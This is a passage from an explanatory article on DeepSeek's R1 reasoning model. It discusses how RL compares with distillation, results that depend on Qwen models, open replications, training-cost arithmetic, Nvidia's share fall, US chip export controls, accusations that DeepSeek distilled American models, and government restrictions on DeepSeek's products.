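By 2026 reasoning models had also settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Models can therefore reach results that nobody had written down for them to copy, but this doesn't show what RL contributed to R1-Zero, an earlier and much weaker model.

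### Why results from Qwen models may not carry over

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which are unusual. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests before any RL. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt. They suspect that Alibaba had trained it on questions joined to their answers, in which case it would not be a true base model. An experimenter who uses the 0.0% score as a baseline may credit RL with abilities that the model already had but the prompt suppressed.

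In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones by 29.1. Spurious rewards like these did little for Llama and OLMo models. The researchers favour the explanation that Qwen already tended to work through problems in computer code, which was useful, and that RL amplified this tendency even when the reward carried no information.

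A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless the experimenters also test a meaningless reward or another family of models. The same doubt applies to DeepSeek's own Qwen2-Math-7B experiment, although it used an earlier Qwen model and a much longer run. R1-Zero was trained from V3-Base, which belongs to a different family. Of the models Liu and colleagues tested, V3-Base was the least likely to answer a question given on its own, as one would expect of a true base model.

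### Distillation compared with RL

DeepSeek distilled R1 into the six smaller models by fine-tuning alone, with two to three passes through the 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1. It expected RL to improve them further.

The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The smaller model also beat GPT-4o on Codeforces, with a rating of 954 against 759, but scored only 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against GPT-4o's 49.9%. The distilled models also need long answers to perform well. When Liu and colleagues limited answers to 3,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 10.0% on AIME.

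Guo and colleagues compared distillation with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of RL brought the model to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while distillation brought it to 72.6% and also gave better results in science and programming. Distillation is the better choice for anyone who wants a good small model and has access to a strong teacher. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, R1, which produced the solutions that the distilled model learned to imitate.

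The result also bears on the pass@k dispute. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation had taught the smaller model methods that it seldom or never produced by itself.

### Three replications

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training code, so outsiders had to rebuild the method from the paper. Jiayi Pan and colleagues published TinyZero on 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release. They applied RL to small Qwen2.5 base models on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 55 + 36 − 19 − 7 = 65. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations, check the totals and revise them, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model did not learn to reason. Pan and colleagues released their code and put the cost at under $30. TinyZero reproduced the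 behaviour on one narrow puzzle, but this does not show that the same approach would work on competition mathematics.

DAPO, by Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, matched DeepSeek's experiment more closely because it started from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in DeepSeek's own comparison. With ordinary GRPO, the model scored only 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result, which suggests that the January preprint had left out important details. The team then made several changes, including loosening the upper limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability and dropping questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. The score rose to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

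Fewer steps do not necessarily mean less computation. Yue and colleagues found that discarding those groups required three to six times as many samples per batch. They also found that the DAPO model's large lead over its base model on AIME disappeared when both models were given enough attempts. Yu and colleagues released their code, their model and a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, which Cai and colleagues later used.

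Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started Open-R1 in January 2025 to rebuild the missing code and data in public. Its best-documented result reproduces the distillation stage. The team collected 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. In the team's own tests, their model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 and 89.0% on MATH-500, compared with 51.3% and 93.5% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. Hugging Face released the data, code and weights. Because the model was distilled from R1, the result confirms that R1's solutions are good training material but does not test R1-Zero's training.

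None of the three repeated R1-Zero's run at full size. DAPO came closest, and it confirms that RL on a 32B base model can produce a large gain without worked solutions.

### The effect of the base model

Early on, DeepSeek tried RL on two small models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion that uses only part of its network for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues advise others to use large models.

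This advice fits poorly with DeepSeek's own success on Qwen2-Math-7B. Liu and colleagues did better with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 27 hours of training on eight A100 chips, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 to 13 of the 30 problems. They released the code and models.

The most likely explanation is that a base model's size matters less than how much relevant mathematics it has learned. Both of the successful 7B models had extra training in mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. RL raised the original model's average on five mathematics tests from 3.3% to only 6.8%. A version with further pre-training on mathematical text and worked problems rose from almost zero just before RL to 20.7% after it.

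GRPO may explain why a weak start holds a model back so much. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 15% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. At a 15% success rate, 93% of groups contain a correct answer. A larger model usually starts with a higher success rate, but extra mathematical training can raise a small model's rate too. DeepSeek does not identify the 7B model that failed or describe its training data, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

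## What did R1 cost, and what did it show about chip export controls?

Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000 in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper. The figure that moved markets in January 2025, about $5.6 million, was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month earlier. Both figures cover only the computer time for the final training runs. DeepSeek spent far more on the work leading up to them.

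### The cost arithmetic

DeepSeek counts cost in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, and DeepSeek assumed it rents for $2. Graphics processors are the kind of chip used to train AI models, and DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The V3 figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the others from *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
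|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and RL | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

R1's cost should include R1-Zero's, because some of R1's training data came from R1-Zero. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips. Guo and colleagues report that R1 took about four days, or roughly 80 hours, on the same chips. Four full days would be 96 hours, which would add about $16,000. This would barely change the total cost, since everything DeepSeek did after V3 makes up only 5% of it.

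Outsiders cannot audit these hours but can check whether the total is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training cost to a model of V3's size and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours, a tenth less than DeepSeek reported. It estimates a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per GPU hour.

V3 was still cheap to train by American standards. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on a better chip, the H100. That is 11 times V3's figure. Both models were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token. V3 uses only 37 billion because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. This is also about an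 11-fold difference, so the design can account for nearly the whole gap in training time.

The $5.87 million covers only the runs that produced the released models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. R1's listed costs also exclude tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, and failed attempts with smaller models and tree search. Salaries are not included either. The total counts hourly rent for the hardware during the hours used, not the cost of buying it.

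Bank of America called the V3 figure "misleading" because of such omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which listed the exclusions directly after the figure. The misleading part was comparing the cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spend in total.

A fairer comparison counts all the chips DeepSeek had. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, valued them at about $1 billion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), but warned that the report might be wrong. That is about 170 times the cost of the training runs, and it excludes staff and electricity. At the implied $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 H800s in V3's training cluster would have cost about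 $41 million to buy.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Reuters put the lost market value at $593 billion, a record one-day loss for any company. Investors reasoned that if a few million dollars of computing could produce a model this good, AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. They were reacting to V3's cost, since DeepSeek did not publish R1's cost until the revised paper eight months later.

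Amodei found the fall "baffling". He argued that a company that learns to train a model for half the money will keep its budget and train a better one, because a better model is worth so much more. For example, $10 million might buy a model that solves 40% of important coding tasks, and $100 million one that solves 60%. If efficiency doubles, those prices drop to $5 million and $50 million, and a company with $100 million still spends all of it to get a model that solves more than 60%.

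This argument is a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Reasoning models strengthen the argument because they write thousands of tokens to answer a hard question, and each token takes computation.

The drop in chip demand that investors feared had not happened by the end of 2026. Supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity by December, according to estimates from the market researcher IDC in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ranked the construction of American data centres among the country's largest peacetime investment booms. Neither source shows that cheaper AI caused the growth,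 which might have happened anyway.

### The chips DeepSeek could buy

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Which chips DeepSeek could buy therefore depended on when it bought them.

| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell to China | Use at DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until the 2022 controls | Early experiments for R1 |
| H100 | Never | Some reported, not confirmed |
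| H800 | Until October 2023 | Training of V3, R1-Zero and R1 |
| H20 | Yes, when R1 came out | Some reported, not confirmed |

The H800 is an H100 with slower connections to other chips, which kept it within the 2022 rules. The H20 is less efficient for training but good at running a finished model. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them.

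DeepSeek could legally have bought every chip it says it used for V3 and R1, and Nvidia described the company's work as "fully export control compliant". But Amodei argues that any H100s DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled. It could instead have rented H100s in a data centre outside China, which US rules largely allowed until November 2026.

### Whether R1 showed that the controls had failed

Some critics of the controls concluded from R1 that they had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to the best American models anyway. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues more cautiously that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target.

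The other lesson was that the controls had backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become efficient. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* partly supports this. DeepSeek worked hard to make its chips compute while they exchanged data, which is especially useful when the links between them are slow. But its other techniques, such as the mixture-of-experts design and arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, cut costs on any chip, so American companies had good reason to want them too.

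In remarks published in 2024, before R1 came out, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters of the controls can cite this as evidence that the controls work. A company lobbying for looser rules might say the same thing, but the remark is also consistent with DeepSeek's reliance on a chip it could no longer buy.

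Amodei made the best-known case that R1 strengthened the argument for export controls. He first argued that DeepSeek had not made a breakthrough in cost. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and he allowed another factor of two because V3 was weaker than the leading American models. V3 should then have cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. He put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with eight times V3's $5.6 million, or about $45 million.

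The claim that V3 was "on trend" holds only if Amodei's guesses are right. In a 2020 paper, his own team suggested that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, the same calculation gives a 3.4-fold saving, and V3 looks well ahead of the trend. Amodei believes that progress has sped up since 2020, and the older figure leaves out gains from better hardware. His fourfold figure is therefore not unreasonable, but it is a guess by the head of a competitor.

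Amodei's argument for controls depends less on V3's exact cost. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that a country can hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion. If controls kept China from getting millions of chips, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a time, and might use it to build still better AI and make their lead last. If China did get the chips, he feared that it would put more of its talent and money into military uses. Greater efficiency makes each chip more valuable, so on this view R1 was a reason to enforce the controls more strictly.

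Amodei also took DeepSeek's reported mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since without them the company would have had only H100s. This argument is less persuasive, because the H800 was good enough to train V3 and R1, so having to use it did not hold DeepSeek back much. Amodei himself said that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint.

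R1 is a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the 2022 rules had allowed. It shows that those rules were too loose to stop DeepSeek from training a model close to the best. It provides little evidence about the 2023 rules, whose effects would appear only as Chinese companies needed more chips than they had stockpiled.

### Evidence from late 2026

By the end of 2026 the gap in computing power was large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. This favours Amodei's side, though it compares two data centres rather than two countries.

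DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips supports the critics of export controls. The company said Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1-Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Controls give Chinese companies a reason to switch to Chinese chips, and switching reduces American influence over them. But serving users is easier than training a new model, and a shortage of the best chips hurts training most.

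A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The need for the rule supports the critics' complaint that the earlier controls leaked. But its likely effect supports Amodei, since unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to this computing power entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

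The critics can also point to how widely American companies use Chinese models. The Republican chairs of two House committees described this use in a November report, with Airbnb and DoorDash among their examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The controls evidently did not stop China from producing competitive models, but the chairs concluded that the United States needed more restrictions. They proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models.

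### The charge that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

If DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of American models, other companies paid part of its real cost. Within days of the market fall, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, which its terms forbid. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, Reuters reported.

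DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it, and R1-Zero's RL used no worked solutions from any model. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that answers from OpenAI's models could have reached R1 through web pages in V3-Base's training data. They add that DeepSeek did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown phase", the last part of pre-training, which used only naturally occurring web text. Their assurance does not cover fine-tuning data.

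The US government went much further in September 2026. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They said DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. They also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the data acquired this way.

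The distillation charge is more credible for DeepSeek's later work than for the original R1's reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after January 2025, too late for the original R1, though DeepSeek could have used some of them for later versions of R1 and V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough, but o1, the model that R1 most resembles, is not on the list. The agencies' account of DeepSeek also includes no logs or account records that outsiders could check.

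If distillation explains much of a Chinese model's quality, the model is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek can do with few chips. Chip controls alone would also be unable to protect an American lead, because a competitor can pay to query an American model and train on its answers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

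### Government restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments also restricted DeepSeek's products, mainly out of concern about users' data. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). By mid-February, the state governments of Texas, New York and Virginia had also restricted it, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had proposed banning it from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

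The federal government moved more slowly. In June 2026 it delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to unnamed sources cited in Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). On 24 July, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a narrower order to federal civilian agencies, which was not published in the Federal Register until 20 October.

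The order, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It exempts national security systems, although a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence systems. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared.

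DHS based the order on the location of DeepSeek's servers in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems. Prompts from federal employees could reveal sensitive information about people or programmes. This risk applies to DeepSeek's app and API, but an agency that runs R1's open weights on its own servers sends no prompts to China. DHS also claims, more vaguely, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security".

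The order covers only who may use DeepSeek's products, so it doesn't show whether chip controls limit what DeepSeek can build. Private companies and individuals in the United States can still use the products, according to The Korea Times.
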